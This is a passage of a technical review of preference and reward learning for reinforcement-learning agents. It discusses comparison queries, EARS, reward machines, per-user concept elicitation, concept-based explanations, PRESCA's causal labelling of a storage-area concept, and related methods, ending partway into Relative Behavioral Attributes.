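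The simplest method changed only the wording of the question. Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their choices slightly towards what total reward would predict. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted their choices, possibly because many people already judge paths that way.

These results give designers a reason to write instructions carefully. They also weaken the claim that anyone can give useful answers without preparation, because a person who must learn to calculate a clip's score before judging it is doing more than recognising behaviour she likes.

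### Asking better questions and starting from more knowledge

Defenders of comparisons reply that the number of answers needed depends on which questions the program asks. Christiano and colleagues had their program ask about the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most, because they expected the answers to be the most informative. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

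*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested how well methods of choosing questions handle misleading features. In some of its six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Successful trajectories end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model can learn to treat calm water as a sign of success and reward the agent for stopping anywhere. Two standard ways of choosing questions often did no better than ordinary preference learning.

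Chen and colleagues' method sorts trajectories into a ranked list. If fifteen are already in order, four answers are enough to place a sixteenth, and the program can then work out how it compares with all fifteen. The method earned the highest average reward on five of the six tasks. On one, where the agent must cross a row of lava, it averaged 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. There were only five runs per task, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. One wrong answer can also put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce several wrong comparisons, and they tested the method on answers with few errors.

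Another reply is to keep asking questions as the agent changes, which had prevented the endless rallies in Pong. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. They took ten new trajectories from the latest agent, had the simulated user compare them with the old ones and with each other, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model still predicted the comparisons well, but the agent still performed badly.

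Pre-training can make the early answers more useful. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the first answers before the agent began learning from it, so that an untrained model would not give the agent habits it could not unlearn. PEBBLE, a system from 2021, has the agent explore without any reward at first, so that the early clips differ enough to be worth comparing. Neither technique helps the reward model determine which of two features that occur together the person cares about.

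*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS, a more recent method that starts from knowledge a language model already has. Two copies of the language model Gemini 3, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss the task and write a few measurable features as code. For a pandemic policy, these might be the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. One question might be whether fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. EARS fits a weight for each feature to the answers, and no agent has to act in the environment.

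The researchers compared EARS with asking Gemini to write the whole reward function from a description. They used three simulations with two intended rewards each, and measured the match with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, on which 1 means complete agreement. The realistic description resembled what a careful person might write, while the detailed one came from a language model that had read the intended reward's code. These are the scores for four of the six rewards:

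| Intended reward | EARS with 2,000 noisy answers | Written from realistic description | Written from detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns: illness, strictness, stability | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Insulin: patient's health | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Gemini did best on the average-speed reward, which takes one line of code. It failed on a second lockdown reward, which also penalises tightening the rules when few people are infected, even though the detailed description gave the weight of each term. EARS scored 0.73 on that reward.

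In another test, Gemini itself answered the comparison questions after reading the same descriptions. EARS still usually produced a better reward than Gemini did when it wrote one directly. With the realistic description, EARS scored 0.85 for the patient's health, compared with 0.27 for the directly written reward. The clearest exception was a traffic reward that balances speed against safe distances. In most of these tests, the language model applied a description better when it judged one trade-off at a time than when it wrote the formula.

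No person answered any of the questions. In the first test, the simulated user was a model fitted to the intended reward's ranking of 500 trajectories, and the researchers scored the results on the same 500. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

EARS also loses part of the original advantage of comparisons, because it asks about totals of named features instead of showing clips. A person who recognises a natural gait when she sees one could not pick it out from a list of totals. The features contributed a great deal to the result. When the researchers replaced them with the simulator's raw variables, the score for the patient's health fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and the score for the cost of treatment from 0.71 to 0.07.

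## The argument for stating preferences in shared concepts

EARS asks useful questions because a language model has already named the quantities that matter. In 2021, Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that people and learning agents should share such names as a matter of course. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Many of the preferences and much of the advice that people want to give an agent are explicit, especially in domains that people designed.
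2. Conveying them through raw behaviour, such as clips or recorded movements, demands too much of people.
3. Users cannot read the agent's internal representations, so they can't state their preferences in those terms.
4. Software can ground human concepts well enough for an agent to act on them.
5. Many users and many systems can reuse a grounding, which spreads the cost of making it.

If all five hold, an agent should have an interface made of concepts its users already understand. The researchers proposed this as a research programme and illustrated it with systems from their own group.

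They left the agent's internal reasoning open, and they also did not want concepts to replace every other channel. A user could still give demonstrations or mark up images. In EXPAND, one of their examples, a trainer judges an action good or bad and names the objects that mattered. An object detector then finds those objects in the image. The agent still learns from pixels, but it uses the objects' locations to interpret the judgement.

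### The Advice Taker

The idea of instructing a program with statements is almost as old as artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it", even if they knew little about how it worked. In McCarthy's example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has facts such as *at(I, desk)* and *at(car, home)*, the goal *want(at(I, airport))*, and rules about when a person can walk or drive. From these it should deduce *do(go(desk, car, walking))*. McCarthy preferred statements to commands partly because a program can combine a statement with information it already has.

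One of McCarthy's rules held that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means "close to", this rule puts everything close to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had used the word only as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it. That answers the logical objection, but anyone who typed in facts using the everyday meaning of "at" could still have misled the program.

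McCarthy also assumed that a separate routine would answer the question "where am I?" and supply *at(I, desk)*. He did not explain how that routine would work, which is a large part of the problem for an agent that sees only pixels.

### Reward machines

Modern reinforcement learning has several formal languages for describing tasks. One of the best known is the reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe in full. It divides a task into a finite number of stages. At each step the machine receives the set of concepts that are currently true, moves to another stage or stays where it is, and gives a reward. In their example, an agent in an office has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations:

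| Current stage | What is true | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | At the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | On a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | At the office, not on a decoration | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | On a decoration | End | 0 |

If none of these conditions holds, the stage stays the same and the reward is 0. The stage acts as a memory, so the agent can earn a reward for doing things in the right order even if its state doesn't record what it has done. The agent chooses each action based on both its state and the current stage. Because the memory is finite, a reward machine cannot express a rule that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a place.

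This format lets a user state a preference separately from the task. Someone who doesn't care about the decorations can delete the two rows that end the episode when the agent steps on a decoration, and drop the matching condition from the delivery row. For the ladder task, a user could add a row that ends the episode without a reward whenever *in_storage_area* is true.

The machine depends on a labelling function, L(s, a, s′), which returns the set of concepts that are true after each move, so it contains the groundings of the whole vocabulary. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) explicitly assumes this function is given. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes that other researchers can already translate ordinary language into reward machines, but the translated machines need a labelling function too. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), nearly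 all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages uses labels that someone programmed by hand from the simulator. That is easy in the office example, where a programmer can look up the agent's coordinates.

A labelling mistake can have lasting effects because the reward machine's state depends on past labels. If the labelling function wrongly indicates that the agent has reached the coffee, the machine moves to "Has coffee", and the agent can then earn the reward by walking to the office without any coffee. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) both study reward machines with unreliable labels.

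Li and colleagues learn the labelling function instead. They train classifiers on a fixed set of trajectories in which every state is labelled with basic concepts, such as "red" or "triangle". The agent can then take any reward machine built from those concepts, calculate its own rewards and train on them. They report that this worked in an image-based grid world and a simulated robotics task, even for behaviours absent from the labelled trajectories. Methods that learned to connect whole instructions with behaviour failed on the same limited data.

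### What one user means by "safe"

In a reward machine, each word has a single meaning for everyone. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, let the meaning differ between users. Their program recommends products such as cars. A parent may call a car safe because of its airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may be thinking of the brakes and roll bars. The program values a product x as

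u(x; w, c) = r(x; w) + w_b c(x)

Here r is the value of the features in the catalogue, given the user's weights w. The concept c(x) is 1 if she would call the car safe and 0 otherwise, and w_b is the bonus she gives to a safe car. The program starts without her weights or her definition of "safe". It can query her about which of two cars she prefers, or whether she considers a particular car safe.

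If a user prefers car A to car B, she may like A's listed features better, or she may think that only A is safe. The program can treat both explanations as possible, or ask her whether each car is safe and rule one out.

Until it has more information, the program recommends the product with the smallest worst-case loss, a rule called minimax regret. Suppose the program has her weights, and safety is worth 5 points to her. Car A, which she has called safe, is worth 6 + 5 = 11 points. Car B is worth 9, or 14 if she considers it safe. Recommending A could leave her 3 points worse off, and recommending B could leave her 2 points worse off, so for now the program recommends B. Asking her whether B is safe would settle the choice either way, without the program having to learn her full definition of safety.

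Boutilier and colleagues' best practical strategy measures how much each kind of uncertainty contributes to the possible loss and asks about whichever contributes more. They tested it only on simulated users, who never contradicted themselves and chose from about 2,100 products. The worst-case loss halved after roughly 12 questions. After 10 questions, the loss users would actually have suffered had fallen to about 2 per cent of its starting value. With more complicated concepts, it took 100 questions to cut the worst-case loss to a sixth.

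The program learned "safe" this quickly partly because it assumed every definition was a short list of features a car must have or must lack, all of them already in the catalogue. The ladder agent has no such catalogue, so PRESCA has to learn *in_storage_area* from pictures.

### Explanations in the user's words

A user who shares the concept *in_storage_area* with the agent can add a rule about it to any task on the grid. The agent can also explain its choices using the shared concepts.

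Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that answers questions of the form "Why not do this instead?" The user proposes another plan, and the system tries it in the agent's own model of the task. If the plan fails, the system looks for a condition that was missing. Suppose the user asks why the ladder agent doesn't go straight to the target and drop the ladder there. The system would find the answer as follows:

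1. It lists the concepts that are false when the drop fails, for example *has_ladder*, *has_plank* and *in_storage_area*.
2. It takes random walks from states in the two plans and tries the drop in the states it reaches.
3. Whenever the drop works, it crosses off every listed concept that is false in that state. A successful drop outside the storage area by an agent with no plank removes *has_plank* and *in_storage_area*.
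4. It names a concept that is left, and reports that the drop failed because *has_ladder* was false.

If the list becomes empty, the system reports that its vocabulary is incomplete, but it can miss a gap if an irrelevant concept passes the test by chance.

If a user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the system looks for concepts that explain the extra cost. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent plans to jump over a skull and reach a key, at a cost of 20. A user might suggest attacking the skull instead, an action the researchers added for illustration. The system would answer that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

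The researchers tested the system on Montezuma's Revenge and on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For Sokoban, they asked students who didn't know the research to play the game and describe the concepts they thought were relevant. Six students produced 25 concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for another. The system found the right explanation in every case, but in one its confidence was only about 51 per cent, because the concept was true so often that its presence was weak evidence.

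Sreedharan and colleagues also compared the explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect an agent's decision. Students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. When a push failed, 23 of them saw a sentence that named the missing concept, and 25 saw a saliency map that included the switch. The first group finished in 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for the second. Both differences were statistically significant. This was an easy test for concept explanations, because the sentence named what was missing while the map only showed where to look.

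In a separate study, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation that named the missing condition to one that only identified the failed action. Fewer preferred the explanations of cost (16 of 20 in the main results, but 14 in the appendix).

### How well the premises hold

**Many preferences are explicit.** Kambhampati and colleagues observe that people invent terms even for skills that are mostly tacit, such as particular moves in basketball. But a term that helps experts refer to a move may not help a beginner make it. Boutilier and colleagues excluded aesthetic and visual qualities from their method because catalogue features may not be able to define them. Spangher and colleagues' later figures support the premise better for code and law than for humour and creative writing. The premise is only that many preferences are explicit, which is probably true, but a designer can't work out from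 it how much of what a particular user wants can be put into words.

**Raw behaviour overloads people.** Kambhampati and colleagues call the mental effort of judging it "intolerably high" but do not measure it. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took only seconds per comparison, so the burden came from needing hundreds or thousands of comparisons. Sreedharan and colleagues' Sokoban result fits the premise, but it concerns explanations rather than stated preferences. Tien and colleagues' experiments with a scratching robot provide closer evidence, since a single flag helped the robot more than extra comparisons did. Someone still had to program the flag, so the advantage of concepts depends on how easily people can ground them.

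**Users cannot read the agent's internals.** Since 2021, researchers have become much better at finding human concepts inside neural networks. In an early example, which Kambhampati and colleagues cite, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had learned to represent many familiar chess concepts. They found these by testing for concepts that people had already named and programmed. If agents commonly represent human concepts, perhaps users could work with the ones an agent already has. Such tests could also make grounding easier, and Sreedharan and colleagues allow for classifiers that read a network's internal activity, but people still have to supply the words. An agent that plays better than any human may also rely on ideas that people have no words for. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that such an agent may have to teach its users new concepts.

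**Concepts can be grounded well enough.** Sreedharan and colleagues' classifiers averaged more than 99 per cent accuracy. However, scripts with access to the games' inner workings labelled the training examples, and no such script exists for images from a camera in someone's kitchen. Each concept in Montezuma's Revenge had about 600 positive and 1,200 negative examples.

Even this accuracy was too low for the simple crossing-off procedure, which can discard the correct condition after a single mistake. If a classifier misses a true concept in 0.28 per cent of states, it has about a 75 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 500 states. Sreedharan and colleagues found that such mistakes did remove the correct condition, so they switched to a version that lowers a concept's probability after each piece of contrary evidence. How accurate a classifier must be therefore depends on how the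 rest of the system uses its labels. Li and colleagues' results suggest that learned groundings can also support training, at least in simulation.

**Groundings can be reused.** Kambhampati and colleagues propose databases of concepts for each domain that many systems and users could share. They expect people to agree on most everyday words, with some cultural variation. The safe car example is the best objection to reuse, because a classifier that has learned the parent's definition of "safe" will give the fast driver the wrong recommendation. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this by learning the concept again for each user, but that loses the work saved by reuse.

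What a word means to one person can also change. Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *What Do You Mean?*, had 36 people discuss the meanings of words with a conversational agent. In one scripted exchange, the agent linked a "good activity" for a friend visiting San Francisco to "thrilling", then said that the friend loved baking and could take a sourdough class. Across the two studies, participants revised their first definitions in response to the agent's suggestions, especially when it added social context like this. However, the researchers wrote the script to create a conflict, and "good" depends on circumstances far more than "in the storage area" does.

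Li and colleagues show that one set of labels can serve many tasks, but in their experiments every task used the same definitions. The case for reusing a concept across tasks is therefore stronger than the case for reusing it across people.

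## Teaching the agent a concept it lacks

Someone has to make a grounding before anyone can reuse it. Sreedharan and colleagues used scripts to label their examples, and Li and colleagues started from trajectories in which every state already had labels. The user of the ladder agent has no scripts or labeled trajectories. She wants the agent to avoid *in_storage_area*, but the agent has no grounding for that concept. She can label examples only by looking at pictures of the grid and saying whether the agent is inside the area.

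Her answers can train a classifier if the pictures include enough positive and negative examples, but random pictures would rarely show the agent inside the storage area. If the area covers four of the grid's 49 cells and the agent spends equal time in each cell, she would have to look at about 1,225 pictures to find 100 positive examples.

PRESCA (PREference Specification through Concept Acquisition) is designed to reduce this number by also using her knowledge of what the agent has to do before it can do something later. Soni and colleagues published it in 2022 and revised it in January 2023.

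### Cause and effect as a guide to examples

The user tells PRESCA that the missing concept comes before a concept the agent already knows. For example, the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder, so *in_storage_area* comes before *has_broken_ladder*. If a move takes the agent from a state s in which *has_broken_ladder* is false to a state s′ in which it is true, the agent must have been in the storage area in s. This holds only at the moment of change, because after the agent carries the ladder out, *has_broken_ladder* is still true but *in_storage_area* is false.

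Some concepts have more than one possible cause. Soni and colleagues write these links as equations that join the causes with "and" or "or". For the finished ladder, the equation is

has_ladder(s′) = has_broken_ladder(s) or has_stick_and_plank(s)

In this version, making a new ladder requires a stick as well as a plank. When *has_ladder* becomes true, PRESCA can infer only that one of its two possible causes was true just before.

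If someone has written a formal model of the task, software can extract the links from it. Otherwise the user has to supply them, which takes some understanding of how the task works. The missing concept must also lead to a concept the agent knows. In the worst case, the agent knows only whether it has reached its goal. That is enough for the storage area, because a broken ladder from there can end up at the target. But it would not help someone who wants the agent to keep off a rug. No step of the task requires standing on the rug, so no change in a known concept would show that the agent had been there. Many rules about what to avoid are probably like this.

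In robotics, *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (Migimatsu and Bohg, 2021) had already used cause and effect to label data. It started from videos labelled only with the action they show. If someone puts a dish in a dishwasher, "dish in dishwasher" is false at the start of the clip and true at the end, so a program can label both moments automatically. The resulting classifiers matched ones trained on full human labels, with a fraction of the human labelling. PRESCA has no action labels, so it relies on changes in a known concept instead.

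It also makes two assumptions about concepts. The first, locality, is that a concept true in one state is usually still true a few actions later. An agent holding an object, for example, keeps holding it until it drops it. The second, rarity, is that a concept is true in only a small share of all states. PRESCA uses locality to find more positive examples near the ones it has, and rarity to find negative examples almost anywhere. Neither assumption is always true. For example, one step can take the agent out of the storage area. But when PRESCA trains the classifier for the concept the user asked for, she labels the states it finds this way. If an assumption fails, she has to answer more questions, but the labels are still correct.

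### "In storage area" from start to finish

Suppose the agent already recognises *has_broken_ladder* without error. PRESCA then works as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to avoid *in_storage_area* and says that this comes before *has_broken_ladder*.
2. The agent takes random actions until *has_broken_ladder* changes from false to true. PRESCA saves the state just before the change, and repeats this until it has 40 such states. It needn't ask the user about them, because *has_broken_ladder* has no other cause.
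3. The agent returns to one of these states and takes a short random walk. PRESCA shows the user the states along the way and asks whether the agent is in the storage area. It continues with new walks until it has 100 positive examples.
4. The agent explores at random for much longer. PRESCA picks states at random from this exploration and asks the same question until it has 200 negative examples.
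5. PRESCA trains a small neural network on the labelled pictures to recognise the concept.
6. The agent trains on the task reward, minus 2 points for every visit to a state that the classifier places in the storage area.
7. PRESCA adds *in_storage_area* to the shared vocabulary for later users.

In the original reward, the agent earns 1 point for delivering a ladder and 2 for picking up the broken one, and loses 0.0045 per step. Without discounting, the broken-ladder route therefore earns 3 points minus the cost of the steps, and the plank route earns 1 point minus the cost of its steps. To pick up the broken ladder, the agent has to be in the storage area for at least two states, one when it arrives and one just after it takes the ladder. The new penalty is therefore at least 4 points, so the broken-ladder route earns less than −1. A plank route of 16 steps still earns about 0.93. (If the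 classifier missed one of the two states, the routes could earn about the same.)

The user never sees these numbers, but PRESCA's designers still have to set the size of the penalty, as they would in any written reward. Soni and colleagues knew all the other rewards when they chose it.

They also describe how to handle the opposite preference, that the agent should pass through a certain kind of state. A flag added to the agent's state becomes true on the first such visit and stays true. The agent earns a bonus when the flag changes, so it can't collect the bonus again by leaving and coming back. They did not test this extension.

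### Longer chains and marked patches

The agent may not know *has_broken_ladder* either. In that case the user can describe a longer chain:

in_storage_area → has_broken_ladder → has_ladder → ladder_at_docker

The last concept is the goal of the task ("docker" is the researchers' name for the target). PRESCA works backwards from whichever concept it knows. Starting from *ladder_at_docker*, it finds examples of *has_ladder* and trains a classifier for it, which it then uses to find examples of *has_broken_ladder*, and so on.

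If PRESCA trained every classifier on the user's yes-or-no answers, each extra link would add many questions. But the intermediate classifiers only have to point to likely examples of the next concept, which the user then checks. PRESCA therefore first trains a cheaper and less accurate classifier for each of them:

1. The user draws a box around the part of the picture that shows the concept. She does this for 15 pictures per intermediate concept.
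2. PRESCA trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The compressed versions make it possible to measure how similar two patches are.
3. PRESCA compares each marked patch with every patch of the same size in a large set of unlabelled pictures. Each picture's score is that of its best-matching patch.
4. For each marked patch, the 5 per cent of pictures with the highest scores become positive examples. The 75 per cent with the lowest average scores across all marked patches become negative examples.

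This method only works for concepts that are visible in one part of the picture, such as *has_ladder* if the drawing of the agent shows what it is carrying. It may not work for "has already visited the crafting station", because the visit may leave no visible trace. The grid makes matching unusually easy because an 8-by-8-pixel patch is the size of one cell (the pictures are 56 pixels wide and the grid has seven columns).

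The labels from patches contain mistakes, and sometimes the resulting classifier is too poor to use, so PRESCA checks the classifier while using it. Suppose PRESCA is using its new *has_ladder* classifier to find examples of *has_broken_ladder*. When the classifier detects that the agent has just got a ladder, PRESCA asks the user whether either possible cause was true in the previous state. If so, the question counts as a success, and PRESCA also asks whether *has_broken_ladder* was true. If the agent had just made a new ladder, the user would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The classifier would have been right, but the state would not be an example of *has_broken_ladder*.

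PRESCA keeps a running estimate ε of how often these questions succeed. It starts at 1, and after each question becomes

ε = 0.9 × (old ε) + 0.1 × (share of all such questions so far that succeeded)

At each turn, PRESCA uses its less accurate classifier with probability ε. Otherwise it asks for an ordinary yes-or-no label, which it saves to train a more accurate classifier. If the first ten questions all fail, ε falls to 0.35, so PRESCA collects ordinary labels on about two turns in three. If it gathers enough of these labels before it has found the examples it needs, it trains the more accurate classifier and switches to it.

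### What the experiment measured

Soni and colleagues tested PRESCA on ten maps of the seven-by-seven grid, each with the objects in different places. A program that never made mistakes took the user's place, answering the questions and marking the patches, always by drawing a box around the agent. The researchers varied which concept the agent knew at the start, and compared PRESCA with a version that used only yes-or-no labels.

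| Concept known at the start | Chain length | Questions, with patches allowed | Patches marked | Questions, without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has_broken_ladder | 1 | 303 | none needed | same method |
| has_ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| ladder_at_docker | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

Every agent trained with PRESCA delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area on all ten maps. An agent trained on the original reward also delivered the ladder on all ten, but entered the storage area every time.

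For the shortest chain, PRESCA asked 303 questions to collect the 300 examples it needed, so almost every answer gave it a usable label. The second link added 78 questions, probably mostly because PRESCA had to find 20 examples of *has_broken_ladder* and 40 of *in_storage_area* and ask the user to confirm each one. The third link added just one question. With that link, the chain starts at the goal, which the agent recognises without error, so PRESCA could collect its first 20 examples without asking about them.

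Each marked patch replaced about ten yes-or-no answers. Marking patches therefore saves the user time if she can draw a box faster than she can answer ten questions. This seems likely, but nobody timed it.

The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but it doesn't test the main claim about efficiency. The researchers did not include a version in which the agent asked about random states, so we don't know how many questions the causal links saved. If the storage area were large or the agent went there often, random questions might have done nearly as well. The researchers also did not report the classifiers' accuracy. They taught one target concept in one small world and tested each agent on the ten maps that made up its whole environment, so the results don't show whether the classifier would recognise a storage area of a different shape.

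The PRESCA paper also does not test the method against learning from trajectory comparisons. It says comparisons would "arguably" need much more feedback, because the user would have to give feedback on the whole task instead of only on her preference. That is true if the agent learns its entire reward from comparisons. A fairer test would use an agent that keeps the known task reward and learns only an extra term for the preference from comparisons.

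Besides the user's answers, PRESCA needs the agent to explore. With the longest chain, the agent has to deliver a ladder by chance at least 20 times before PRESCA can train its first classifier. That is feasible in a world small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table, as it did here, but a robot that moved at random in a real kitchen might never deliver anything.

### Learning from simpler data first

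Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, reduce the number of labels in a different way. Their user wants a robot arm to place a mug near a can, and has to teach it what "near" means. In use, the robot sees objects only as point clouds, the sets of points in space that a depth camera records. A network that learns directly from these needs far more labelled scenes than one person could provide. But the robot trains in a simulator, which also contains each object's exact position, orientation and size. The researchers use this simpler data as an intermediate step:

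1. The user labels simulated scenes as showing the concept or not.
2. A small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes.
3. That network labels 80,000 more simulated scenes without any human help.
4. A larger network learns from these labels to recognise the concept in point clouds, and the robot uses this second network in the real world.

They tested nine spatial concepts, including "above", "near" and "upright". After 500 answers from a simulated user, the final networks classified at least 80 per cent of new scenes correctly for most concepts. Half of the test scenes were positive, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Networks trained directly on point clouds did no better than chance on six concepts and eventually reached about 70 per cent on the other three, which can mostly be determined from the positions of the point clouds alone.

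The researchers then had a program move objects to wherever the learned concept scored highest. At least slightly more than half of the resulting positions actually satisfied the concept. This is worse than the accuracy on ordinary scenes suggests, perhaps because searching for the highest score also finds positions that the network scores highly by mistake.

Bobu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions, which PRESCA's experiment did not do. For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes contained only about eight positive examples for every hundred negative ones. Slightly changing a known positive example and asking about the result helped considerably, especially when the user had answered few questions. PRESCA's short random walks work on the same principle, so this is indirect evidence that they also reduce the number of questions needed. Mixing random scenes with scenes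 where the current network's predictions were most uncertain helped too.

In another version, the user arranged the objects herself to show what she meant. Her examples were more informative, but an expert needed ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes, compared with two minutes to label 100. Asking the user a few questions about the concept itself also sped up learning. For instance, if she says that size doesn't matter for "upright", the small network can ignore the objects' sizes.

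At two minutes per hundred labels, PRESCA's 303 questions would take about six minutes to answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so they could have answered between 70 and 120 comparisons in that time. To be as quick, comparisons would have to teach the agent to avoid the storage area in about a hundred answers. This estimate is rough because the labelling speed comes from an expert looking at different pictures, and the true number could be quite different.

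The simulated users in these tests normally made no mistakes either. When the researchers reversed some labels at random, the method usually coped with error rates of 1 to 10 per cent, but a rate of 25 per cent severely harmed its performance. Real people probably make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, such as a mug that is only fairly near the can, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that random errors may not represent this well. They ran the trained networks on a real robot arm, which found suitable positions for objects it had not seen before, but they did not test concepts taught by real people.

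Both methods use knowledge that the finished agent does not need. PRESCA needs a causal link, while Bobu and colleagues' method needs a simulator that contains the right quantities. PRESCA would not help a user who wants a robot to keep off a rug, but the second method could if the simulator records where the rug is.

### Going where the questions are useful

Since PRESCA, researchers have paid more attention to what the agent does between questions. *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (Li and Silver, 2023) describes a robot that plans how to reach situations it is unsure about. The robot starts with the names of the concepts, 50 demonstrations of the tasks, and one positive and one negative example of each concept. The concept *Covers*, for example, is true if a block completely covers a target region. The robot quickly learns that a distant block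 does not cover the target, but it may be unsure about a block that covers half of it. Blocks never start half covering the target, so the robot has to put one there before it can ask.

The robot measures its uncertainty by training several networks for each concept and averaging their predictions. It asks about any concept for which its confidence is below about 99 per cent. It chooses its next actions by simulating many short plans and carrying out the one whose states have the most total uncertainty.

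In three simulated environments, this robot solved about as many new tasks as one that asked about everything at every step, while asking far fewer questions. It also learned from far fewer actions than a robot that chose its questions the same way but moved at random. PRESCA explores at random, so similar planning might shorten its search considerably. However, the robot received a list of objects and their measurements instead of pixels, and it could plan with an exact simulator, both advantages that the ladder agent lacks. A script answered the robot's questions.

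The robot asked most often about the concepts that were hardest to learn. "Covers" accounted for 84 per cent of its questions in one environment, whereas "light on", which depends on a single measurement, accounted for under 2 per cent in another. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prepositions in an older agent that learns from a human instructor. That agent gathered more examples of difficult words, with an average of 4.67 for "near". This figure is hard to compare with the hundreds of labels in Bobu and colleagues' tests because it counts only the examples that the agent did not know or got wrong.

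Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, studied agents that need several concepts at once. One network turns the picture into concepts, and a second chooses every action from those concepts alone, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues wanted concepts only as an interface. An earlier method used between 1 million and 15 million labels to train such agents. LICORICE came close to the best possible reward with 300 to 500 labels in three simple environments, 3,000 in the Atari game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. Each label gives the value of every concept in one picture, so 300 labels in DoorKey, a small grid world with 12 concepts, contain 3,600 values, or 300 per concept. The per-concept figure is close to PRESCA's, although some of the values are positions instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers assumed an annotator who makes no mistakes.

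LICORICE spreads its questions throughout training, because a better agent reaches situations that a beginner never sees. When Ye and colleagues asked all the questions in a single round, the reward on a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart fell from 100 to 53 per cent of the maximum. The change made almost no difference in the other three environments where they tried it. PRESCA collects all its examples from random behaviour before the agent learns to follow the preference. Collecting them this way is probably safe on a small grid that a random agent can cover, but riskier where only a skilled agent reaches the states that matter to the user.

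They also tried replacing the person with GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images. With its labels, the agents reached 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds, and less than 25 per cent in the other three environments. The model did poorly with exact positions and with speeds, which a single picture can't show. It dates from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

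Researchers have started to save labels in the same way when training reward models for language models. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* describes a model that uses concepts such as helpfulness to predict people's choices between answers, and that requests the concept labels it expects to be most informative. The paper reports that the model learns the concepts from fewer labels this way, without predicting choices less accurately.

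## Adjusting named attributes, and how much feedback it saves

A classifier for *in_storage_area* returns true or false, which is enough to keep the ladder agent out of one part of the grid. A true-or-false classifier doesn't help someone who wants her robot to walk more softly, because every gait is soft to some degree. Relative Behavioral Attributes (RBA), which Guan and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in 2023, puts such attributes on a scale. The user watches the robot walk, asks for more or less of a named attribute, and repeats this until she is satisfied.

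The method divides the work between builders and users. Builders, such as the engineers of a self-driving car, start with recordings of the same task done in many ways. They label some of the clips by attribute, and a program uses the labels to learn a reward function that takes attributes as inputs. Users then only adjust those inputs. If a user wants an attribute that the builders left out, she may have to supply the labels herself.

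Guan and colleagues built two versions of RBA. RBA-Global gives every clip a score on each attribute and lets the user search for the scores they want. RBA-Local makes a small change to the clip the user has just seen.

### RBA-Global: a score for every clip

The builders put clips in order for each attribute, for example from the least soft to the softest. A neural network f then learns to give each state s a number for attribute α, and the strength of the attribute in a clip is the total over its states:

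ζ(clip, α) = Σ f(s, α)

The program fits f with the Bradley-Terry model, but the formula now gives the probability that one clip shows more of the attribute, instead of the probability that a person prefers it:

P(clip 1 is softer than clip 2) = exp(ζ₁) / (exp(ζ₁) + exp(ζ₂))

In the experiments, scores could range from −20 to 20. With two attributes, each clip has a pair of scores, v = ⟨softness, step size⟩.

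Next, the program learns a reward function r(s, v\*), where v\* is the pair of scores the user wants. This step needs no further human labels. The program picks a recorded clip, treats its scores as the target, and takes two other clips. It labels clip i as better than clip j if i is closer to the target by more than a small margin ξ:

‖vᵢ − v\*‖ < ‖vⱼ − v\*‖ − ξ

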